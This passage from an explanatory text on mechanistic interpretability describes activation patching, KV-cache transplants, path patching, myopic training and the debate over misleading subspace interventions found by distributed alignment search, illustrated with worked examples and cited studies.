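If the swap makes the model answer 131, the dots may have lost information it needed, or the foreign vectors may have disrupted it in some other way. Almost any disturbance can produce a wrong number, but very few would produce exactly 149. When Brauer and colleagues swapped dots on sets of equations, the swap changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%. Reporting only the first figure would make the transfer look over five times as common as it was.

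Control swaps can show whether the effect is specific to the donor. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched the last word position of a rhyming prompt to make the model rhyme with a different word. At the best layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 96% of the time and Qwen3-32B 90%. The models almost never switched when the patch used zeros or activations from an unrelated prompt. These peaks come from a single pair of rhyme words, so they may not be typical.

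Even a full swap to 149 doesn't show what information the dots passed on. It could be the age, 56, or the finished sum, 149. It could also be the name "Beethoven", with the model looking up the age at the answer position. Both prompts add 93, so all three would lead to the same answer.

A donor with a different number to add can separate some of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with sums of three numbers, where the target is 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 and the donor is 3 + 9 + 7 = 19. If the model adds the first two numbers first, replacing the target's 6 with the donor's 12 should give 12 + 8 = 20, which is not the answer to either question.

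For the dots, the donor could ask for the number of symphonies that Beethoven wrote plus 12, which is 9 + 12 = 21. The target is still the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The possible contents of the dots now predict different answers:

| What the donor's dots pass on | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 128 |
| The name "Beethoven" | 56 + 93 = 149 |
| The retrieved number, 9 | 9 + 93 = 102 |
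| The finished sum, or both 9 and 12 | 21 |

An answer of 102 would still be slightly ambiguous, because the dots might carry the name and a signal to look up the number of symphonies. This donor also differs from the target in several ways, so it is best used as a follow-up to the matched pair.

Thavarasa and Sukumar used such a design to separate a condition from the answer that depends on it. They gave Gemma-3-4B a number above 5 and the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", so the answer was "dog". One donor prompt reversed the rule and kept the number above 5, so its answer was "cat". Another reversed the rule and used a smaller number, so its answer was also "dog". They patched the activations at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time.

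In layers 20 to 22, the first donor never changed the answer, although its own answer was "cat". The second changed it to "cat" 97 to 100% of the time, although the donor and target runs both gave "dog". The position was therefore passing on whether the number was greater than 5, which the model then combined with the target's rule. From layer 23 onwards, the first donor changed the answer 99% of the time and the second never did, so the position was now passing on the answer word. At the number's position, patching had its largest effect in layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. Patching a single layer from a single donor would have shown only a small part of this.

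### One layer's vector or the whole cache

Replacing the fourth dot's vector after layer 30 changes the dot's keys and values only from layer 31 upwards, so the answer position can still read the original ones in the first 30 layers. As with erasure, later layers can also copy 35 from the question back into the dot's vector. The fifth to tenth dots can read the swapped vector too, so some of the effect on the answer may come through them.

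A KV-cache transplant replaces a dot's keys and values at every layer. Brauer and colleagues run the model on both prompts, copy the donor's cache entries for the filler positions into the target's cache, and then let the model produce the next token. The answer position can no longer read anything from the Mozart run at the dots, and the dots' own layers can't restore that information. If the researcher transplants only the fourth dot, however, the later dots' entries still contain whatever they had already read from the original fourth dot.

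The transplant is therefore the better test of whether the dots as a whole pass on the age, while single-layer patches are better for finding the layer at which the age becomes available. The effect of patching several layers together isn't necessarily the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than that sum.

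Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged caches between two models instead of between two questions. They fine-tuned language models to behave in particular ways, such as always responding in German, and swapped each one's cache with that of the original model. Both versions read the same prompt, so the tokens matched exactly. The original model largely switched to German when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model largely stopped using German when given the original's. The cache was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

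Other behaviours gave different combinations. A habit of writing out reasoning transferred to the original Llama model through the cache, but the fine-tuned Llama kept the habit without its own cache. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly didn't transfer. In one task, giving the fine-tuned model the original's cache for the whole text made 17 to 41% of its outputs fall into repetitive loops, which shows damage rather than a transfer of the original model's behaviour. The effects were also concentrated at a few positions. For some behaviours, adding just the last prompt token to the transplant made a substantial difference.

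### Positions in a model that counts objects

Patching and probing can point to different layers of the same position. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two methods in a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black shapes in an image. The model counted perfectly on the test images. It divides each image into squares and gives each square a position. Its answer comes from an additional position, called CLS. Every position can attend to every other, unlike in a language model.

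In the simplest pair, the donor image contained shapes A and B, and the target contained only A:

| Position copied from the donor | Layers where the answer changed from 1 to 2 | How well a probe read the count there |
|---|---|---|
| B, into an empty square | Early | Poorly |
| A | Middle | Weakly, but improving |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% accuracy |

The result for A is the most surprising because A is in both images, so copying its vector doesn't add a shape. By the middle layers, the vector must have contained some information about the rest of the image. In the final layers, probes predicted the count from the vectors at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying these vectors no longer changed the answer.

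Some of this inertness is built into the network, because there is no attention after the last layer to carry information from A to CLS. But in a test with four shapes, patching A had already stopped working three layers from the end, when A could still have affected the answer. The count could also be decoded from CLS with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, where patching CLS had no effect. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the count at CLS. Huang and Chang suggest that attention may still be writing to CLS at that stage, in which case it could replace the donor's count with the target's.

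The middle-layer positions don't seem to contain an exact count. When the donor had three shapes and the target had one, copying the activations for the shape they shared raised the answer to 2 but never to 3, which fits the probe's weak performance. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one small model. Their results are a good reason to patch every layer when testing the dots, not just the layer where a probe predicts the age best.

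*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports that probes could read information from Pythia models early in training, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. This is only weak evidence that information becomes readable before it becomes useful. The study did not swap activations between runs. Its largest effect, 0.016, was also below the noise level for the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033), so the study could easily have missed real effects.

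### What a successful swap supports

Suppose that, over several hundred new pairs, copying the activation at the fourth dot after layer 30 has an average effect of 0.6, the score for the donor's answer rises, and swaps from unrelated prompts have no effect. The researcher can then make a use claim: on questions of this form, the model's answer depends on information at the fourth dot after layer 30 that determines the person's age. If the researcher transplanted the dots' whole cache instead, the claim would cover the dots but not any particular layer. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results don't extend beyond the kinds of prompts tested, so the claim would not cover sums with two unknown ages, for example.

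In a normal run, the dot and the question both carry the same age, 35. The swap makes them carry different ages, and the effect measures which one then has more influence on the answer. The dot may have this influence even if it only received the age from the question mark, so an effect of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the computation happens at the dot.

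## Telling a position that computes a value from one that stores or relays it

A successful swap can't show whether the model looked up Beethoven's age at the fourth dot or only copied it there, because the patch replaces the vector at that position however the information got there.

A patch can succeed at a position before the model has computed anything there. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) patched four models on prompts such as "The capital of France is", copying in vectors from a donor prompt, such as one about Japan. In the early layers, copying the country token's vector produced the donor's answer 90 to 100% of the time, and copying the last token's vector did so about 2.4% of the time. In the late layers, the rates were 2 to 4% for the country's token and 88 to 97% for the last token. In the first few layers, the country's vector encodes little more than the word "Japan",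 so success there doesn't mean that the model had already retrieved "Tokyo". The reversal shows at which layers the last position stops depending on the country's position, but not whether it received the country or the capital.

### What local computation requires

To claim that a position $p$ works out a value, a researcher needs evidence for four things:

- The operands, which are the inputs to the calculation, reach $p$.
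- The finished value does not reach $p$ from another position.
- Changing an operand on its way to $p$ changes the value as the function demands. If $p$ adds, raising one operand by 2 must raise the result by 2.
- Blocking $p$'s own update, meaning what its attention and MLP layers add to its vector, removes the value's effect on the output.

It is hard to show that $p$ doesn't receive the finished value from another position. A probe on the vectors that attention brings to $p$ might miss the value when it is there, or might find it only because the probe itself added the operands. Sometimes the causal mask rules this out, because no position can hold a value that depends on a later token. If Mozart's name is a single token, the model can't have looked up his age at any earlier position. The mask can't rule this out for the dots, because they come after the whole question.

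### The same sum in three networks

Suppose a network answers (3 + 4) × 2 = 14 by doubling, at its answer position, a value it gets from position $p$. In one version, $p$ reads the 3 and the 4 and adds them. In another, an earlier position $q$ adds them and $p$ copies the 7. In both versions, a probe decodes 7 at $p$, ablating $p$ makes the answer wrong, and patching $p$ from a run on (5 + 4) × 2 changes the answer to 18.

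To tell them apart, the researcher changes the 3 to a 5 only in the message from the first operand to $p$, and freezes $q$'s output at its value from the original run. If $p$ adds, it now gets 5 + 4 = 9 and the answer is 18. If $p$ copies from $q$, it still receives 7 and the answer stays at 14. Freezing $q$ is essential because if the researcher changed the 3 to a 5 everywhere, $q$ would also compute 9, and both networks would answer 18.

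An answer of 18 still leaves another possibility. Position $p$ might pass on the two operands separately, with the answer position adding and then doubling them. Freezing the output of $p$'s MLP, which does the adding in the first version, tests for this:

| Intervention | $p$ adds | $q$ adds and $p$ copies | $p$ forwards both operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch all of $p$ from (5 + 4) × 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
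| Change the first operand's message to $p$ from 3 to 5, with $q$ frozen | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Change $q$'s message to $p$ from 7 to 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Change the first operand's message to $p$, with $q$ and $p$'s MLP frozen | 14 | 14 | 18 |

It is best to repeat the test with several numbers. If $p$ adds, messages of 6 and 8 should give 20 and 24, a pattern that simple damage is very unlikely to produce. A real model may also do both, with $p$ adding the operands and receiving a copy of the sum. Its answer might then move only partway, and the researcher should not describe either position as the only place where the addition happens.

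### Blocking, patching and freezing routes

The simplest way to test a route is to block attention along it. Setting every head's score for position $j$ to $-\infty$ at position $i$, before the softmax, makes the weight $a_{ij}$ zero, so $i$ reads nothing from $j$ in that layer. The softmax then spreads the lost weight over the other positions, so the head reads more from them than it normally would. For example, if a head's weights on three positions were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

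*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which calls this method attention knockout, warns that the information may already have moved between the two positions in earlier layers. It may also travel through other words, as it seems to have done in Lasri and colleagues' tests. A block with no effect is therefore weak evidence that nothing important travels directly between the positions at those layers, though a block that changes the answer is good evidence that something does.

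Path patching changes the message instead of removing it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 Small, defines the method for a sender, which is an attention head, and a set of receivers, which are either the inputs of other heads or the final vector:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered run, while freezing every other attention head at its original output. Save what the receivers get.
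3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receivers' activations with the saved ones, and measure the change in the output.

The freezing in step 2 blocks every indirect path through another head, and therefore through another position, since only attention moves information between positions. To test positions, the researcher can get the same effect by giving $p$ its own altered copy of the first operand's keys and values. Every other position still reads the originals, so the change doesn't reach $q$.

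A researcher can also patch all the routes that a hypothesis treats as unimportant and check that the output stays the same. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) tested the baseline hypothesis that nothing important passes through two induction heads in a two-layer model. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Path patching changed the model's loss by an average of 0.702 per token, so the hypothesis was clearly wrong. To test whether $p$ only copies from $q$, the researcher would patch every route from the operands to $p$ except the one through $q$. If $p$ only copies, the answer should still be 14.

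Finally, freezing the output of an MLP shows whether that MLP does the work. If changing an operand turns the vector that enters the MLP at $p$ from $m_p$ into $m_p'$, the frozen version is

$$x_p' = m_p' + \mathrm{MLP}(m_p)$$

Freezing the MLP's output at $p$ leaves the changed operand in the residual stream, where later positions can read it, but stops that output from changing in response. The researcher can freeze an attention output in the same way, in case attention does the adding. The freeze should cover several neighbouring layers, since otherwise the next MLP at $p$ may respond to the new operand instead.

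### Adding at the last token

Mamidanna and colleagues ruled out the arrival of a finished sum by preventing earlier positions from ever forming one. They called their first method context-aware mean ablation. Unlike ordinary mean ablation, it averages a position's vector only over prompts with the same token at that position:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t(\mathbf{x}') \mid x'_t = x_t\,\right]$$

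Here $x_t(\mathbf{x}')$ is the vector at position $t$, after the chosen number of layers, when the prompt is $\mathbf{x}'$. In 42 + 20 + 15, for example, the vector at 15 becomes an average over many sums that end in 15 but start with other numbers. It still represents 15 and that the prompt is a sum of three numbers, but it contains no information about 42 or 20.

The second method, attention-based peeking, restricts which positions each token can attend to. In one setting, a token could "peek" at everything before it, and in the other, it could peek only at itself. In both settings, it could also attend to the start token, which acts as an attention sink.

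They applied these methods to Llama-3-8B in stages, numbering its 32 layers from 0 to 31. First, they extended the ablation upwards from layer 0. Accuracy on A + B + C held up when the ablation covered layers 0 to 14 but collapsed when it also covered layer 15. Next, they stopped every token except the last from attending to the others in the remaining layers, which did not reduce accuracy further. Then they cut the last token's own access to the others, starting from the top layer, and found that it needed this access only in layers 15 and 16, after which the model could finish the calculation at the last token alone.

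The resulting subgraph, a reduced version of the model, correctly solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model gets right (a faithfulness of 0.995). Since no earlier position in the subgraph had access to two operands, none could have passed on A + B or the total. All the adding must have happened at the last token position, so the subgraph meets the requirement that is usually hardest to establish.

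Two further results are consistent with this account. The researchers could remove 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two transfer layers and still get 95.5% accuracy. Three of the remaining five heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three operands. The logit lens reliably decoded the correct answer at the last token only from around layer 24, well after the transfer had finished.

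The choice of ablation mattered. The researchers tried four alternatives for the waiting stage, such as copying each token's input embedding directly to layer 15 or running each token through the early layers by itself. All four reduced faithfulness to zero. A researcher who had used only one of them might have concluded that the positions need to exchange information much earlier.

The table gives the faithfulness of the Llama subgraph on other problems. Pythia and GPT-J were too inaccurate on problems with three numbers to test there. Their subgraphs also use different layers from Llama's. Both have nine waiting layers, followed by seven transfer layers in Pythia and eight in GPT-J.

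| Problem | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.995 | 0.995 | | |
| A + B − C | 0.944 | 0.974 | | |
| A − B + C | 0.312 | 0.967 | | |
| A − B − C | 0.995 | 0.983 | | |
| A + B | 0.854 | 0.771 | 0.620 | 0.647 |
| A − B | 0.987 | 0.889 | 0.551 | 0.506 |
| A × B | 0.710 | 0.503 | 0.780 | 0.794 |
| A ÷ B | 0.887 | 0.779 | 0.490 | 0.440 |

The 0.312 may partly reflect a weakness of the full model, because Llama-3-8B solves only 29.6% of A − B + C problems. Faithfulness also depends on the prompt's wording. For A + B, the subgraph's faithfulness rose to 1.000 when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is", but it was 0.005 when the same sum appeared in a story about cookies and 0.001 when it appeared in Python code. Llama-3-8B solves nearly all of these, so it must use routes that the subgraph lacks. All the tests used models whose tokenizers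 give each number a single token, unlike the tokenizers of Qwen and Gemma.

Even a faithfulness of 0.995 doesn't prove that the full model adds in the same place. A model might normally compute A + B at the second number but still be able to do the whole calculation at the last token when it has to. To see what the full model relies on, Mamidanna and colleagues cut the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Cutting it in layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and cutting it in layer 16 did so on all but two. Cutting it in layer 13 also hurt performance on A − B + C and A − B − C, even though the subgraph has no transfer in that layer and still solves A − B − C almost perfectly. The full model therefore seems to use at least one route that it doesn't need.

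Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary in the unpruned model, using sums of two numbers of up to three digits. Yan numbers the layers from 1, so Yan's layer 17 is layer 16 in the earlier study. Up to layer 16, patching every token except the last from another problem produced that problem's sum about 99% of the time, and patching the last token never did. From layer 17 onwards, the results reversed. Zeroing all attention outputs in layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or higher, but zeroing those in layer 17 as well reduced it to about zero.

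These results show that everything needed for the answer reaches the last token by layer 17. They don't show whether it arrives as two operands or as a finished sum, since patching all the earlier tokens would transfer either. The second operand's position can attend to both operands, so the model could have added them there. The pruned model shows that this isn't necessary for most sums. Path patching from each operand directly to the last token would be the natural way to check whether it happens anyway.

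*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) looked for the operands at the final token. Both appeared as the top-ranked token after an attention step in 45 to 49% of problems, and neither appeared among the top predictions after any MLP. We would expect this if attention delivers the operands to that position to be added there. However, the study reports that the model mostly passes on only one operand. A correct sum needs both, so the other probably arrives in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

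### Facts resolved before the last token

The results differ for questions that combine two facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify the performer, John Lennon, whom they call the bridge entity, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of", because it might be guessing those answers from a familiar association.

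To read the activations, they used Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue the text. That prompt contains short descriptions of people, places and companies, so the model tends to describe whatever the vector represents. Across six models, they recovered the bridge entity from the last token of the song title in 41 to 78% of cases. On questions LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at that token at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last token of the original prompt at layer 13.5.

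For a one-word title like "Imagine", the causal mask keeps earlier positions from receiving information about which song the question names. So if the title's vector really contains John Lennon, the model must have retrieved him at that position. The decoding is the weaker part of the argument, because Patchscopes runs the vector through more of the model's layers, and these may retrieve the performer from a vector that contains only the song and the word "performer". The test was also lenient, since it tried every layer as the place to insert the vector and counted a success if any of three generations named the right person.

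Biran and colleagues also blocked the last token's attention to the title, seven layers at a time. With this test, Patchscopes, and a vocabulary projection like the logit lens, they detected information moving from the title to the last token in 78 to 97% of the correctly answered cases. A case counted if any of the three methods detected it, so this is not purely causal evidence. Blocking attention also doesn't show whether the last token received "John Lennon" or only "Imagine" from the title.

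They also tested questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts. They suspected that the model sometimes identifies the performer too late, when the remaining layers no longer have access to the information about spouses. To give the model more layers to work with, they copied a vector from a later layer to an earlier one at the same position. For 32 to 66% of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This supports their explanation, but a 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs of layers, so a few successes may be luck.

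Later studies have tested whether the bridge entity matters at the earlier position. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) examined a model that runs the same layers several times, on chains of ten facts. Probes found each bridge entity at the token for the relation that produces it. The study then replaced only the part of the vector that identifies the entity:

$$h_p' = h_p + P\left(h_p^{\text{donor}} - h_p\right)$$

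where $P$ keeps only the directions that the probe uses for entities. The replacement affected later steps in the chain, so the model was using the entity itself and not just something else at that position. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order on two-step questions. By layer 5 the bridge entity had a high probability at the first relation's token, and only after that did the final answer rise at the second relation's token. This second result comes from the logit lens, and the study presents the bridge entity's role as a conjecture at that stage.

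Ordinary pretrained models don't always follow this pattern. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) applied the logit lens to facts about authors that Qwen2.5-7B has learned. At the end of prompts such as "Hamlet was written by", the author was among the lens's top ten tokens for 78% of the facts. In prompts like "The person who wrote Hamlet died in", the author was among the top ten at the title for at most 0.1% of the facts, at every layer from 8 to 26. Replacing the vector at the title at layer 8 with the model's own representation of the author raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.39. The replacement should have helped much less if a usable representation of the author had always been present, even in a format the lens might miss.

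*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also reports evidence against a strict order of steps, from applying Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at the subject's last token at layer 4.61 on average, and the answer appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 10.11. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. The model can't have derived the answer from a bridge entity it had not yet retrieved. However, these figures are averages of the first layer at which decoding works, so the entity may have been present earlier in a form that was harder to decode.

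Liu and colleagues suggest that the early answer works like an intuition, and that the rest of the prompt makes it more likely before the model has followed every step. When they corrupted activations in the early layers, the last few tokens mattered more than the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3. An early trace of the answer may therefore influence a weaker model's choice but not be the main way a stronger one reaches the answer.

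Retrieving even one fact may involve more than one position. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, MLPs at the subject's tokens gather many facts about it, and attention at the last token then extracts the one that answers the question. Agarwal's results fit this account. From layer 10 onward in Llama-3-8B, patches at the last token could change which kind of fact the model gave, but they could change which country the fact was about only from layer 20 onward. Information about the kind of fact seems to reach the last token before information about the country, and could help attention there select the right fact. If so, describing either the subject's position or the last position as the one that retrieves the capital would be incomplete.

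The same complication affects Mozart's age. Suppose the donor question is about Chopin, who died at 39, so its answer is 132. Suppose also that both names have the same number of tokens. The researcher can give all ten dots the donor's keys and values for the name, while everything else, including the question mark and "Answer:", still reads the originals. If the dots look up the age, the answer should move towards 132. If they copy it from the question mark, this change should have little effect, and giving the dots the donor's keys and values for the question mark should move the answer instead.

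A move towards 132 would still be ambiguous if the name's vector already contained the age. The researcher should therefore change the name's keys and values only in layers where a probe can't yet read the age from that vector. If the answer still moves towards 132, the next step is to freeze the MLPs at the dots. The answer should return to 128 if those MLPs look up the age.

### Work done only for later positions

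A model might compute 35 at a dot, where the next token is only another dot, to prepare for later positions. This is called pre-caching, and preparing a rhyme long before the end of a line would be an example. Wu and colleagues compare it with an alternative they call breadcrumbs, in which the features that help with the next token also happen to help later.

They separated the two by changing how models learn. If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights that the model uses at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$, the normal training signal is

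$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at position $i$ that reduces errors at later positions $j$. Myopic training keeps only the term with $j = i$. Later positions can still read earlier ones, but training no longer rewards the model for preparing information for later use.

Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task that is difficult without preparation. Each position received a random number $x_n$ and a switch. The model had to output $x_n$ when the switch was off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it was on. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help with the output there, but it makes later sums much easier. After normal training, a linear probe found this value at position $n$ after the first of the model's two layers. With the switch on 30% of the time,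 the error was 0.0030 after normal training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

On ordinary text the difference was small. A GPT-2-sized model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Removing the incentive to prepare therefore eliminated only about 6% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. In the Pythia models, the gap grew with size, starting from the 70-million-parameter model.

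A small gap doesn't mean that all the computation happens at later positions, because breadcrumbs are also computed at earlier positions and used at later ones. The experiment tests why the model learned to do this earlier computation, not where it happens.

The token after a filler token is usually trivial to predict, so the features computed for that prediction (breadcrumbs) offer little help with later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers padded with zeros to five or ten digits. The extra zeros improved accuracy after normal training but reduced it after myopic training, which suggests that the normally trained model had learned to use the extra positions to prepare for later tokens. But the researchers didn't trace what it computed at the zeros, and they suggest that longer inputs also make it harder for attention to find the right digits.

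A position may hold information it doesn't need for its own prediction because it is preparing that information for later positions, or because the model uses the same weights at every position. Rofin and colleagues divided the training signal for each feature into a direct part from the next token, a pre-cached part from later tokens that read the position, and a shared part from everything else. They applied this method to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, the 95% confidence interval for the shared part's contribution was 2.93 to 9.91, compared with 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part. The direct part's interval included zero. In this model, the information a position didn't need came more from shared weights than from preparation.

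## Checking that an intervention has not misled you

An edit can change the answer as predicted by causing a computation that the model never normally performs. This can mislead researchers, who usually conclude from a successful edit that the model uses the edited part in the way they predicted. The risk is greater when an algorithm chooses what to edit, or when a researcher searches thousands of positions for one where an edit works.

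### Patching along a single direction

Swapping the whole vector at the fourth dot doesn't show how the vector encodes the age. To find out, researchers often swap only the part that lies along one direction $v$ of length one:

$$h' = h + \left(v \cdot h^{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h\right) v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its value from the target run. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to choose $v$, adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until the swap makes the model give the intended answer as reliably as possible.

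*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes how an intervention can mislead. Suppose the dot's vector has two coordinates. The first is −1 for people who died before 50 and 1 for everyone else, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 for every question. The paper calls the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

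| Copied from Beethoven's run into Mozart's | Patched vector | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The projection onto the diagonal $v$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for Mozart and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for Beethoven, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$. Because the two differ in the disconnected coordinate, the patch also adds 1 to the dormant coordinate, giving it a value that no question produces. This changes the answer, even though $v$ never passes on the age in a normal run.

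The study found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. It used the same kind of sentences about John and Mary as Zhang and Nanda, in which the model must name the person who receives an object. The model needs to track which name came first. DAS found a direction for this inside the MLP of layer 8, where earlier work had found little contribution to the task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. The table compares this direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream after the same layer. The percentages show how much of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits, disappeared.

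| What the researchers swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction's effect depended heavily on its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP vector slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later layer, so for this test the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if the heads that copy the correct name couldn't read it.

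They expect misleading directions to be common in MLPs between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. They even found one with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching the residual stream instead and confirming the result with other kinds of evidence.

### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, a group that includes developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object mainly that removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction fail.

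A small network from the original study turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value, whose direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, carries the signal, so patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives only 1.8.

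That number depends on leaving the shortened vector at a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their point, but patching along the same direction at length 1 gives the hidden vector $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the same direction after the removal, so it also gives 5. With only one output number, the test can't distinguish the two. The general point still stands, because activations often vary in directions that don't affect later layers, and a useful direction may include some of that variation.

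Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. They add that a 50% fall in the logit difference can mean very little, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as one. But in the GPT-2 experiment, the model initially preferred the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1, so this example doesn't describe it. A stronger criticism is that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction may only make the model output one particular answer.

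Both sides agree that these directions exist and are probably common. They disagree about whether an MLP with no overall effect might still contain two real signals that cancel out. The original study considers this unlikely, partly because the effect still appears when the weights are random, but it acknowledges that there is no settled definition of a true explanation. For a claim about a position, the practical question is only whether swapping the whole vector there also has the effect.

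Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make that comparison systematically. If $w$ is the direction in which the output rises fastest and $\Delta$ is the donor's vector minus the target's, then for small changes the effect of patching along $v$ is approximately

$$e(v) = (w \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole swap. In the example with Mozart and Beethoven, $w = (0, 1)$ and $\Delta = (2, 0)$. The diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes 1 and the other diagonal contributes −1, for a total of 0. Swapping one part of a vector can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

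This can happen even where the model does use the variable. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, swapping the whole vector and swapping only along the variable's own direction each have an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207. A method that maximizes the effect will select the halfway direction, although it isolates the variable less cleanly.

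Across six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. In one film review, swapping the whole vector at a verb moved the answer 9% as far as swapping the entire input did, while swapping only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far. Most of this excess arose because the last word's attention to the verb rose above its normal level, and freezing the attention weights removed nearly all of it.

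Testing on new examples doesn't solve this problem, because the same excess usually appears there too. Changing what DAS optimises helps much more. At the last vector before the output, DAS trained in the usual way had median effects of 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of swapping the input, depending on the model. When DAS was trained to match the effect of swapping the input, its effect came within a median of 3% of that target.

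A region may still hold information even if a whole swap there has no effect, because another position may hold a copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also swapped each region together with one other region from the same layer, and the results barely changed. Swapping pairs would not detect copies spread over three or more regions.

### Activations that never occur in normal runs

The patched vector (0, 1) in the first table is an off-distribution activation, one that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily such activations arise. Suppose all the natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper reports similar departures with three common methods, including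 a version of DAS.

Such a departure is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers do not respond to it. It may also be harmless if they respond only to a value's sign and the edit changes only its size. The same edit could still invalidate a claim about what happens inside those layers.

Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful case. A small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. The third unit's value is

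$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and it is 0 for every natural input. One member of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). The researchers add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to obtain (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit is now 0.5 and the other two are 0, so the network answers A. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the edit had worked through the normal mechanism for class A, although natural members of class A never activate this unit. For the other member of class B in the example, the same edit works through a unit that class A does use. An average over both would conceal the difference.

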